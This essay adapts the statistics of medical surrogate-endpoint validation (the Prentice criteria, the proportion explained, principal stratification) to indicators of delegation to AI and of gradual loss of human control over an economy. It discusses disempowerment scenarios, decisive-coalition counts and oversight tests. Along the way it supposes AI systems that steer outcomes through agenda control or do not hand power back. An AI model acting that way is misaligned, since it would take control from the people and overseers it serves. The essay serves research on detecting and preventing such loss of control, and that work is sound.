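# Surrogate endpoint validation as a model for validating leading indicators of delegation to AI

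## Surrogate endpoints, leading indicators and delegation to AI

A surrogate endpoint is an early measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when they judge whether a treatment works. Blood pressure is the usual example. Patients rarely feel their blood pressure, and doctors lower it to prevent strokes and heart attacks. But counting strokes takes a long time. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gathered 18 trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with a placebo or no treatment. Those trials ran for between one and eight years on average, and the largest enrolled more than 17,000 people. A trial that measures only blood pressure can finish far sooner. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024)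 lists one that measured it two months after randomisation, as a substitute for stroke, heart disease and death.

Surrogates are common because they save time. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based about 60% of its approvals of new drugs and biologics over the past two decades on surrogate endpoints. It also reports that most of the surrogates used in FDA drug approvals lacked high-level evidence of validation. Medicine has a well-developed theory of when an early marker may stand in for an outcome, but has applied it unevenly.

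Some researchers worry that people could gradually lose control of the economy as AI systems take over its work and decisions. This loss might not become clear for years, and by then it might be hard to reverse. An early measure would help, and a sector that automates before the others, such as software development, is a natural place to look for one. Asking whether a measure from one sector could stand in for the outcome across the whole economy is like asking whether a blood-pressure reading can stand in for a stroke.

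### Markers and outcomes

Much of the medical vocabulary comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines a biomarker as a characteristic measured as an indicator of a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to treatment. The definition excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. Those are true endpoints, the outcomes that matter in themselves (medical writers also call them clinical endpoints or target outcomes). For example, a blood-pressure reading is a biomarker and a stroke is a true endpoint.

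An intermediate endpoint lies between the marker and the final outcome. It matters somewhat in itself, and doctors can observe it sooner than the final outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give exercise tolerance and the frequency of angina as examples. A heart patient who can walk further benefits even if the treatment does not lengthen her life.

Biomarkers and intermediate endpoints are kinds of measurement, and either can serve as a surrogate endpoint, but only for a particular outcome. A doctor can use repeated blood-pressure readings to diagnose hypertension, and a drug company can use the same kind of reading as a surrogate for stroke in a trial. The second use needs much more evidence.

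### Three uses of an early measure

The working group sorts biomarkers into seven categories. Outside medicine, it is usually enough to distinguish three uses: monitoring a state, forecasting an outcome, and evaluating an intervention.

A doctor may measure a patient's blood pressure at every visit to check whether the patient's hypertension is currently under control. The readings are useful for this purpose if they are accurate and frequent enough to catch a change.

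Forecasting also requires a stable association between a measure and a later event, but the measure does not have to cause the event. Among people who have already had a heart attack, high blood pressure indicates a greater risk of another, so a doctor can use it to decide whom to follow closely. Economists use the term "leading indicator" for a measure that moves before an outcome and helps predict it, whether or not changing the measure would change the outcome. Building permits predict construction jobs reasonably well, but giving permits to people with no plans to build would create no jobs.

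Judging an intervention by an early measure requires knowing that the intervention's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the outcome. Only this use requires a surrogate in the strict sense. An association that supports a good forecast can fail here, and Weir and Taylor describe three ways this happens. The marker may accompany the disease without causing it. It may lie on only one of several causal pathways, so that changing it has little effect on the outcome. Or the treatment may have effects outside the disease process that the marker does not register. The failure can be severe. Some antiarrhythmic drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased deaths. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when an intervention improves a marker that is associated with better outcomes, yet patients do worse.

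A leading indicator becomes a surrogate when someone uses it to decide whether a policy has worked. Suppose a government tracks the share of software changes that AI systems put into service without a person's approval, and a rising share has in the past accompanied weaker human oversight of the firms concerned. The share is then a useful leading indicator. Now the government requires a person to approve every change, and the share falls to nearly zero. If the minister concludes from this that oversight has been restored, the minister is using the share as a surrogate. But oversight may not have improved, because the approvers may be clicking through hundreds of changes a day without reading them. The earlier record couldn't have shown whether the requirement would restore oversight, because nobody was trying to lower the share at the time.

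Calling an indicator "valid" therefore means little without saying what it is valid for. The working group treats validation as specific to a purpose, and warns that a measure good enough for one use is not necessarily good enough for another. A government might reasonably monitor a measure of delegation to AI, and even plan around it, long before it had grounds to use that measure to evaluate its own policies.

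### Adoption and delegation

Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system so that no person decides it case by case. Adoption is broader and covers any use of AI tools, whether or not a person still makes the decision. A programmer who asks an AI system for a draft, reads it and then chooses whether to put it into the product has adopted the tool without delegating the decision. Her firm has delegated if it lets the system write, approve and release changes by itself. Similarly, a bank whose loan officers read an AI-written summary of each application before deciding has adopted AI, but it delegates only if the system itself grants or refuses the loans.

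Adoption and delegation often rise together, but they need not. A firm can give AI tools to every employee while people still make every decision. It can also delegate a great deal while its number of human users falls, since a decision that no person makes has no user in the ordinary sense. Counts of users, licences or queries therefore measure adoption, and inferring delegation from them requires a further argument.

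*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why delegation might matter on the scale of a society. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in most functions, that dependence weakens, and so do the ways people deliberately influence economies and states, such as strikes, consumer choice and voting. Firms come under competitive pressure to "adopt and delegate authority", and those that keep strict human oversight fall behind. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. It could end in a loss of human control, where people can no longer steer or reverse what the economy and its institutions do.

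Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an argument about incentives, and they grant that individual people still make most economic decisions, with exceptions such as automated trading, logistics and product recommendation. They expect that the economy could look healthy by the usual measures, with fast growth and rapid technical progress, while human influence over it declined. If they are right, output figures could not serve as an early warning, and we would have to measure something else.

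If the pressures to delegate to AI are general, they should appear first in the sectors where AI systems first become capable enough. Software is a plausible candidate because so much of the work is digital and machines can test a good part of the result. Below, "sector signal" means a measure of delegation in such an early sector, taken as a sign of what the whole economy will do. However, programmers can often reverse a bad change within minutes, and in most places they need no licence to practise. Hospitals and courts differ on both counts. Programmers might therefore delegate early for reasons that never apply in hospitals and courts, and then the signal would predict little beyond software.

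The comparison with medicine runs roughly as follows. The right-hand column is a proposal; there is no established usage to report.

| Medical term | Blood pressure and stroke | Proposed counterpart for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | Stroke | Loss of human control over an economy |
| Candidate surrogate | Blood pressure | Sector signal, such as the share of software changes released without a person's decision |
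| Intermediate endpoint | Exercise tolerance (from heart disease) | Whether people in one firm or agency can still override and reverse AI decisions |
| Intervention | A blood-pressure drug | A law, a company rule or a design change that alters how much people delegate |
| Single unit | A patient | A firm, a sector or a country |
| Trial | A randomised comparison of drug and placebo | A policy change or experiment with a comparison group |

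### Three levels of evidence

Bujkiewicz and colleagues wrote their report for a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, which published it in May 2026. They set out three levels of evidence for a surrogate, of which level 1 is the strongest. Most agencies in the field use some form of this scheme.

Level 3 requires a plausible mechanism. Specialists must be able to explain, from what they know of the disease, why the marker and the outcome are associated and why a treatment that changes the marker should change the outcome by doing so. For example, sustained high blood pressure damages arteries, including those that supply the brain. The task force calls this level "necessary but not sufficient". Reviewers normally insist on a mechanism, especially where no trial evidence exists yet, but good data showing no relationship between marker and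 outcome outweigh even a convincing mechanism.

Level 2 evidence is an individual-level association, meaning that people with a worse marker tend to have worse outcomes. Large cohort studies followed people over time and found more strokes and heart attacks among those with higher blood pressure. Such evidence is often observational, so other differences between the people may explain part of the link. It supports forecasts, but for judging a treatment it does not rule out any of the three failures that Weir and Taylor describe.

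Level 1 is a trial-level association. To test for it, researchers compare whole trials to see whether the treatments that moved the marker most also improved the outcome most. This takes many randomised trials that measured both. Lassere and colleagues did this for blood pressure and stroke with their 18 trials. Under their main assumption about measurement error, differences in how far the drugs lowered systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) accounted for about 41% of the variation between trials in stroke reduction. For diastolic pressure, the lower number, the figure was 64%. Their model predicted a benefit against stroke only if a new drug lowered systolic pressure by at least 7.1 millimetres of mercury more than the control treatment did.

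Those figures are respectable but some way from perfect prediction, even though specialists regard blood pressure as the closest thing they have to a gold-standard surrogate. The result also depends on the outcome being predicted. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists lower blood pressure as a validated surrogate for reduced mortality as well as for stroke. But when Lassere and colleagues repeated their analysis with deaths from all causes, they could not find any reduction in blood pressure large enough to predict a benefit. They had chosen trials that recorded strokes, so this is only weak evidence against the link with mortality. It does mean that validating a marker for one outcome does not validate it for a broader one, which matters for indicators of delegation to AI because loss of human control over an economy is a very broad outcome.

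The same three levels apply to a sector signal. Level 3 would require an argument like the one made by Kulveit and colleagues, along with a specific reason to expect other sectors to follow the early one. Level 2 would require records showing that firms, sectors or countries that delegated more later lost more human control. Level 1 would require a collection of policies or experiments that changed the amount of delegation in some places but not others, with both the signal and the later level of human control recorded each time.

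There are arguments from mechanism, but no published study appears to have validated a sector's delegation signal in this way, by testing it against an economy-wide loss of human control at level 2 or level 1. This conclusion is based on limited searches, and there may be relevant work in economics or management research under another name. For now, a sector signal is at best what the working group calls a candidate surrogate, one still being evaluated for its ability to predict the outcome. That evaluation is difficult because there is not yet an agreed way to count losses of human control in the way that hospitals can count strokes.

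## The outcome to be predicted: loss of human control over an economy

To validate a surrogate, researchers must be able to tell when the true endpoint has occurred. In the blood-pressure trials this was fairly easy, because doctors broadly agreed on what counts as a stroke, and some patients had one while most did not.

Loss of human control over an economy is much harder to use as an outcome because it has not happened. Every country on record has the same value for it, so a sector signal cannot correlate with it. Researchers could wait for the first case to provide some variation, but by then an early warning would be useless.

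There is also only one world economy, so lessons from losing control of it could not be used to protect another. Doctors can validate surrogates against death, even though it is irreversible, because what they learn from one group of patients helps the next. Researchers could treat countries as separate units, and for some purposes they should. But countries trade with one another and often buy AI systems from the same few companies, and Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic competition to push states towards AI as their rivals adopt it. Two hundred countries with correlated outcomes provide far less evidence than two hundred patients whose outcomes are independent.

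The loss might also be permanent. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US policy research organisation RAND, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons. AI systems that were in control would have to choose to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI systems from every institution that used them would be expensive and complicated. His point about skills has some support in economic theory. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which accurate AI advice weakens people's reasons to learn things for themselves. Because their learning also adds to a stock of general knowledge that everyone draws on, that stock shrinks, and the model has a tipping point when it reaches a critical level. A lasting loss of knowledge is therefore possible under the model's assumptions, but the model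 is not evidence that a real economy is close to one.

Nobody could observe that a loss of control is irreversible, because a government that has failed for five years to take back its ports from AI systems might still succeed in the sixth. Cancer doctors have a similar difficulty establishing a cure, and often report five-year survival instead. A usable definition of loss of control would need a convention like this, such as counting control as lost once attempts to reverse AI decisions have failed repeatedly over a stated number of years.

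The starting point is uncertain too. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they would like to measure have no external reference point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and questions whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even today. The decline may have begun long before AI. This doesn't refute the worry about AI, but if human control was already falling a little each year, a study that simply compared the years before and after AI would attribute the whole fall to AI.

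### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. Their scenarios suggest different observations in each case:

| What to observe | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
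|---|---|---|
| Output | Grows fast | May still grow fast |
| Labour's share of GDP (about 60% in the US for over a century) | Falls towards zero | Near zero, with little to replace the lost income |
| What households can afford | As much as before or more, thanks to capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income | Less land, energy and other necessities, though entertainment may be abundant |
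| Government | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to decide what laws to pass and to write them | People cannot understand the law without AI help, and the state removes them from critical processes |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI systems make most of what people read and watch | AI systems make culture mainly for other AI systems |

Absolute disempowerment would probably show up in statistics that governments already collect. Kulveit and colleagues think it might begin with rising costs for goods that take a lot of resources to produce, and only later make some necessities unavailable. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because many familiar statistics would improve. For culture, they compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways have livelier art and closer ties between tribes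 than ever before, yet remain marginal within the states they live in.

Labour's share of GDP falls in both cases, but it is a poor measure of control because it tracks who earns the income rather than who makes the decisions. It could fall close to zero without any loss of control if machines did nearly all the work in a country whose citizens owned the machines and voted on what to make. It could also stay the same while people lost control, if firms kept all their staff on full pay to carry out instructions from AI systems. Consumer spending, about 70% of US GDP, has the same weakness, since a government could maintain it with transfers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that income and influence go together, but this is one of the claims a validation study should test, and a study that defined control by income would assume it.

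People may also disagree about which of the two outcomes is the true endpoint. Someone who cares only about welfare could see relative disempowerment as an intermediate endpoint, worth watching because hardship might follow. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss in itself, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. They grant, however, that the cultural version is not obviously bad. If loss of control means people can no longer steer or reverse what the economy does, relative disempowerment counts as loss of control once it goes far enough, however comfortable people are. Researchers would not detect it by measuring poverty or health, so they need a measure of control.

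### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure control directly using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a concept that *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group chooses accordingly, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

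Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. A small committee shows what these measures pick up. Five members decide by majority, so any three who agree get their way. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, which gives ten minimal coalitions. Now let AI systems take over the seats one at a time:

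| Seats held by AI systems | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first person with an AI system removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI seats, people can decide without an AI system only if all three of them agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide without any person, and people can't decide anything without an AI system's support. The composition of the coalitions therefore gives an earlier warning than the number of human seats. The number and size of the coalitions give no warning, because every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members.

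Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. Going by the table, the wording of such a rule would matter a great deal. A rule requiring people to hold most of the seats would permit two AI members and leave only one coalition in which people decide by themselves.

The committee's loss combines two of the three pathways that Moon and Boudreaux describe: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold deciding roles, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Either can happen alone. For example, if the committee kept its five people and added two AI members, a majority would then take four votes out of seven, and only 5 of the 35 possible four-member majorities would be all human.

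The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options an AI system has left out. A standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* shows how strong it can be. Three people rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, as when B beats C and then loses to A.

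An AI system that only set the order of the votes could therefore choose the result. The three people would still hold every vote, and every minimal coalition would still be all human. Most groups don't have preferences that form a circle like this, but an AI system that drafts the shortlist can also leave an option off. Anyone counting coalitions would need to record separately who chose the options.

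The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this state. Gafni (2025) gives one reason to think it could last. He studied groups that use a voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. When voters' preferences are independent and don't favour any option in advance, only a dictatorship is safe from being voted out. Intuitively, a dictator always gets her way, so she has no reason to choose a rule under which she sometimes wouldn't. The theorem covers only formal votes, though, and institutions also change through strikes, bankruptcies and court cases.

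The terminal state also differs from loss of human control. A jury that must be unanimous is in the terminal state because it has exactly one minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, yet no AI system is involved. The committee with five AI members has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the terminal state even though people have no say in it. Anyone monitoring the distance to the terminal state would also have to check who was in the coalitions.

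*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) cautions that the power formal rules confer helps predict behaviour but cannot predict it alone, which also limits any count based on those rules. Three of the five members might be copies of one AI model that always vote together, so the two people never affect the result. Or people might hold all five seats and always follow the same AI recommendation. The formal count would look worse in the first case, but the people would have equally little influence in both.

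An economy also has no list of decision-making seats. Moon and Boudreaux say their measures apply to a wide variety of decision-making processes, and they want organisations and governments to track them across domains over time. To apply the measures to a whole economy, someone would still have to choose which decisions to include and how to weight them. Counting a central bank's interest-rate committee and a supermarket's ordering system equally would be absurd, but any other weighting could determine the result. For now, the measures seem best suited to bodies with written rules, such as company boards, courts and regulators.

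### The objection to adoption figures

Adoption figures are much easier to collect than coalition counts. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would be pleased that AI was doing so much valuable work. Adoption figures could count a programmer who builds exactly what she wants the same way as one who no longer understands her own product.

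I think this objection is right about adoption, and part of it also applies to delegation. A firm that lets an AI system approve its routine expenses has delegated those decisions, but it has not lost control if it can take them back next week. Treating a measure of delegation as a measure of lost control would require further evidence.

The post suggests several ways to supplement adoption figures, including interviewing people who use AI in a given sector and asking people whether they feel disempowered. Interviews could distinguish the two programmers. But Boudreaux warns that losing control might feel like a convenience or a relief, and people cannot report options they never saw. Surveys can also end up measuring how much delegation people would accept, and a person who rejects it may already live with a good deal of it. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, found that 30.6%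 of its respondents were comfortable with AI generating their arguments in civic debate, and 9.5% with AI attending meetings in their place. Only 3.7% most wanted an AI system to make community decisions for them.

The post also mentions formal measures of empowerment, which roughly capture how many different goals someone could achieve from their current position. As a counterexample, it describes a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, whose owner could in principle do anything but has no idea how. Applying such a measure to an economy would also require a model, which nobody has, of everything people could do in it and what would follow.

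Another suggestion is to test whether people can predict what a system will do, although prediction is only a partial measure of control. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than someone who prompts an AI system and picks from the results. Researchers could run this test with few resources by asking managers to forecast an AI system's decisions on new cases. The measure is partial because a commuter can predict train times without having any influence over them, and a patient can choose and dismiss a surgeon without being able to predict each cut.

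The most promising suggestion is to send human overseers examples that they ought to flag and see whether they do. This test has a right answer and does not depend on how anyone feels. It can expose "rubber-stamping", where a person formally approves AI decisions without judging them. A commenter on the post points out that the test would still miss institutional failures. An overseer may spot the problem, but her employer may respond slowly, or not at all for fear of liability. A better test would follow the planted example until somebody stopped or corrected the decision.

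### Candidate intermediate endpoints

Researchers can observe whether people in one firm or agency can still change what its AI systems do, though they cannot observe an economy-wide loss of control. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide an AI system's authority is. Moon and Boudreaux add that organisations should assess whether they could restore human decision-making. These ideas point to three candidate intermediate endpoints, but none is an established measure yet.

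**Successful human override** is the share of attempts to reverse an AI decision in which the reversal takes effect and lasts. It covers only the decisions people try to reverse. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month, and staff try to reverse 100 of them and succeed 90 times. A year later, they try only 10 times a month and succeed every time. The success rate has risen from 90% to 100%, while the number of decisions people changed has fallen from 90 to 10. The system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. Inspectors could reduce this problem by picking decisions at random and asking staff to reverse them. Even then, the ability to reverse one loan would be weak evidence of the ability to reverse a bank's whole lending policy.

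**Time to restore human operation** is how long an organisation needs, after switching off its AI systems, before people can run it at a stated level of service. The level has to be stated because a hospital could return to paper records within an hour and still be able to treat only half its patients. Statisticians could analyse these times much as they analyse survival times in medicine. If a hospital had not recovered when a seven-day drill ended, they would record its time as "more than seven days" rather than discard the case.

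This candidate comes closest to the true endpoint because it directly tests whether people can reverse their dependence on AI. But it would not show whether they would choose to. A bank might be able to restore human operation in two days but never do it, because its competitors would take its customers in the meantime. The test would also not show who was directing the bank while the AI systems were running.

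**The share of approvals that change a decision** is the fraction of AI proposals under human review that the reviewer rejects or substantially alters. It is easy to collect, since many firms already log approvals, but difficult to interpret. If an AI system makes mistakes in 2% of its proposals, a reviewer who catches all of them scores 2%, but so does one who rejects 2% of proposals at random. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero, as does a careful reviewer whose AI system made no mistakes that month. Planting errors among the proposals would help distinguish these reviewers, and experiments could measure how often reviewers slip into routine approval.

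Delegation can also raise the share of proposals that reviewers change, even as human control falls. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 proposals and change 20, a share of 2%. The firm then lets its AI system handle the 900 most routine cases alone. Reviewers see the 100 hardest cases and change 15 of them, so the share rises to 15%. This increase would make human review look more effective, although the firm has delegated far more and its staff have changed fewer decisions. Researchers would also need to count the decisions that no longer reach a reviewer.

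Despite these faults, the candidates have an advantage over the true endpoint because they vary. Some firms could restore human operation in a day and others might need months, so researchers could check whether the firms that delegated more were also slower to recover. These outcomes would also matter in themselves, as exercise tolerance does for a heart patient. A hospital that cannot function without its AI systems has a problem whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

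The results would not add up to a measure for the whole economy, though. A hundred firms might each pass a restoration drill by calling in the same few dozen specialists. If all hundred had to switch off their AI systems in the same week, most would fail.

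## The formal criteria for a valid surrogate

Even if researchers had recorded how much many firms delegate and how quickly each could restore human operation, they would still need a rule for deciding when one measure may stand in for the other. Statisticians have worked on such rules since the late 1980s. They write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint.

For delegation, Z is a policy or an AI deployment, S is the sector signal, and T is human control over the economy. In the examples below, a higher value of S looks better, as with the share of software changes that a person still approves. The scales for T are invented. In a real study, an intermediate endpoint would have to replace T.

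### Prentice's definition and criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), which was that S is a surrogate for T only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. This is stricter than current usage. The reporting guideline by Manyara and colleagues, for example, requires only that researchers expect the surrogate to predict the treatment's benefits or harms.

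Under this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for the particular treatments that a trial compares. In Prentice's example, a record of how much people smoke might be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programmes that prevent cancer by getting people to smoke less. It would be useless in a trial of a drug that prevents cancer in people who go on smoking. Similarly, the share of software changes that a person approves might help to compare two approval rules, but not two ways of training the approvers, because better training changes how well people review and may leave the number of reviews unchanged.

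To make the definition testable, Prentice turned it into conditions on data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set them out as four criteria, where P(T | S) means the distribution of T among cases with a given value of S:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
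3. The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last criterion on the list, independence, is the most important and is very demanding. If people approve 80% of software changes at two firms, at one by choice and at the other because a law requires it, the criterion requires both firms to have the same level of human control on average. The criterion is not met if people who are legally required to approve changes tend to do so without reviewing them.

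Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a short proof that independence is the right thing to require. For an outcome that either happens (T = 1) or doesn't, the chance of the outcome under a given treatment is a weighted average over the values of S:

P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

Under the independence criterion, the first factor is the same with and without the treatment. If the treatment also has no effect on S, the second factor is the same too, and the average cannot change. So any treatment that changes T must also change S, and a large enough trial that measured only S would detect it.

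The reverse does not follow, because a treatment can change S without changing T. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a case with 1,000 imaginary patients, half of them treated, and a surrogate with the values 0, 1 and 2. The risk of the outcome at these values is 20%, 50% and 80%, with or without treatment. Treatment raises the share of patients at 0 from 10% to 30% and the share at 2 from 30% to 50%, but these changes cancel and the overall risk is 56% in both groups. Prentice had excluded effects that cancel exactly, as these do. He thought this exclusion would usually be harmless, but that researchers would have to justify it from what they knew of the link between S and T.

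His longest example shows how hard independence is to achieve. Trials of breast cancer screening take many years if they count deaths, so he considered counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis face almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. Otherwise screening could save lives among them without affecting the count. But the definition must also be narrow enough that earlier screening makes no difference to a diagnosed woman's risk of dying from the disease, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

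A yes-or-no signal of delegation would have the same difficulty. Suppose a regulator counts a firm as "automated" once its AI systems release more than half of all changes by themselves. A policy that cut this share from 45% to 10% might greatly increase human control, but the count would not change. Lowering the threshold to 10% would capture that policy's effect, but the count would then miss a policy that cut the share from 95% to 15%.

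Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogate endpoints. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which produced important differences between its groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the difference in heart disease deaths that its investigators expected. A risk factor may need to stay low for years before any benefit appears, and the benefit may never make up for the earlier exposure. A firm that has just restored human approval after five years without it could be in a similar position if its staff have forgotten how the product works.

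### When no remaining effect appears

To test the independence criterion, researchers fit a statistical model of T that includes both S and Z, and check whether Z still has an effect after adjusting for S. A clear remaining effect refutes the surrogate, but finding no clear effect does not confirm it, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine. The trial followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. About 8.8% of the placebo group had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 6.9% of the treated group. The drug's estimated effect, in log odds, was −0.26. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol after one year reduced the estimate to −0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. The data were therefore consistent with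 the independence criterion. But because the standard error was 0.13, they were also consistent with any remaining effect from a small harm to a benefit of about −0.39, which is larger than the drug's whole estimated effect.

Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. They call this the proportion explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

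A value of 1 means that no treatment effect remains after adjustment, and 0 means that adjustment made no difference. For cholesterol the estimate was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. So cholesterol explained at least some of the drug's benefit, but the interval is too wide to show much more.

The proportion explained can come out at 591% because it isn't a true proportion. Suppose a policy changes T by −0.5, and after adjustment for S the remaining effect is +0.1. The proportion explained is 1 − (0.1 / −0.5) = 1.2, or 120%. One possible reading is that the policy does 0.6 of harm through S and 0.1 of good by another route. If the remaining effect were −0.7 instead, the formula would give −0.4, or −40%. Even an estimate between 0 and 100% depends on how the analyst measures the effect. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*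 (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) notes that a high proportion computed from the coefficients of a survival model may not be equally high when computed from survival rates.

Precision is a greater practical problem. Freedman and colleagues calculated how often a study would show that a surrogate explains at least half of a treatment's effect on T when it actually explains all of it. If the effect on T was twice its standard error, about what the cholesterol trial achieved, a study would show this 39% of the time under favourable assumptions. If the effect was four times its standard error, the figure would be 92%, but doubling the ratio takes roughly four times as many patients. Buyse and Molenberghs add that researchers who could measure a treatment's effect on T that precisely would hardly need a surrogate.

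Their data show that a close link between S and T does not solve the problem. In a trial with 190 patients losing their sight to macular degeneration, they asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart at six months could serve as a surrogate for losing three lines at one year. The odds of the later loss were about 19 times higher among patients with the earlier loss, but the proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern, the interval would have been 0.22 to 0.75, which would have shown that the early loss was an incomplete surrogate. A study of 190 firms could easily find a strong association between delegation and slow recovery from a shutdown, and still reveal almost nothing about whether delegation captures a policy's effect on recovery.

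### Hidden common causes

Something else may also influence both S and T, and more data would not remove this problem. Randomisation protects the comparison between treated and untreated groups, but not a comparison among cases with the same value of S, because S is determined after the treatment has begun. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, give this as the reason later statisticians rejected causal claims based on Prentice's method.

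An invented example shows what can go wrong. Half of firms are careful and review software changes whether or not a rule requires it, while the other half are careless and review only under a rule. Reviewing adds 20 points of control in any firm, and being careful adds another 20 for reasons unrelated to review, such as better training.

| | Reviews without the rule? | Reviews with the rule? | Control without the rule | Control with the rule |
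|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | Yes | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| Careless firms | No | Yes | 40 | 60 |
| Average | | | 60 | 70 |

The rule raises average control by 10 points, only by getting careless firms to review, so reviewing captures the whole effect. A researcher who cannot see which firms are careful assigns the rule at random and checks the independence criterion by comparing firms that review. These firms average 70 with the rule and 80 without it, because only careful firms review by choice. The rule therefore appears to lower control by 10 points among firms with the same signal. The proportion explained is 1 − (−10 / 10) = 2, or 200%, and the researcher would reject the signal.

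The same error can make an incomplete signal look perfect. Suppose the rule also pays for a system that lets any firm undo bad changes, and that this raises control by 10 points at every firm. Firms that review now average 80 with the rule and 80 without it. No effect remains after adjustment, so the proportion explained is 1. But the rule now raises control by 20 points on average, and half of that comes from the undo system, which the signal does not measure.

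Researchers can reduce this kind of bias by also measuring the common causes and adjusting for them. For firms, these would include size, skill, how much they can spend on oversight and how dangerous their mistakes are, but it is hard to be confident that such a list is complete. Le Coent and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly define the effects through S and outside S in causal terms, but they acknowledge that these methods also often rest on strong assumptions.

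### Principal stratification

One way around the problem is to group cases by the two values S would take, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, rather than by the value observed. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed this method, called principal stratification, in 2002, and Weir and Taylor describe it. Cases that share the same pair of values form a stratum. The treatment does not change which stratum a case belongs to, so comparisons within a stratum keep the protection of randomisation.

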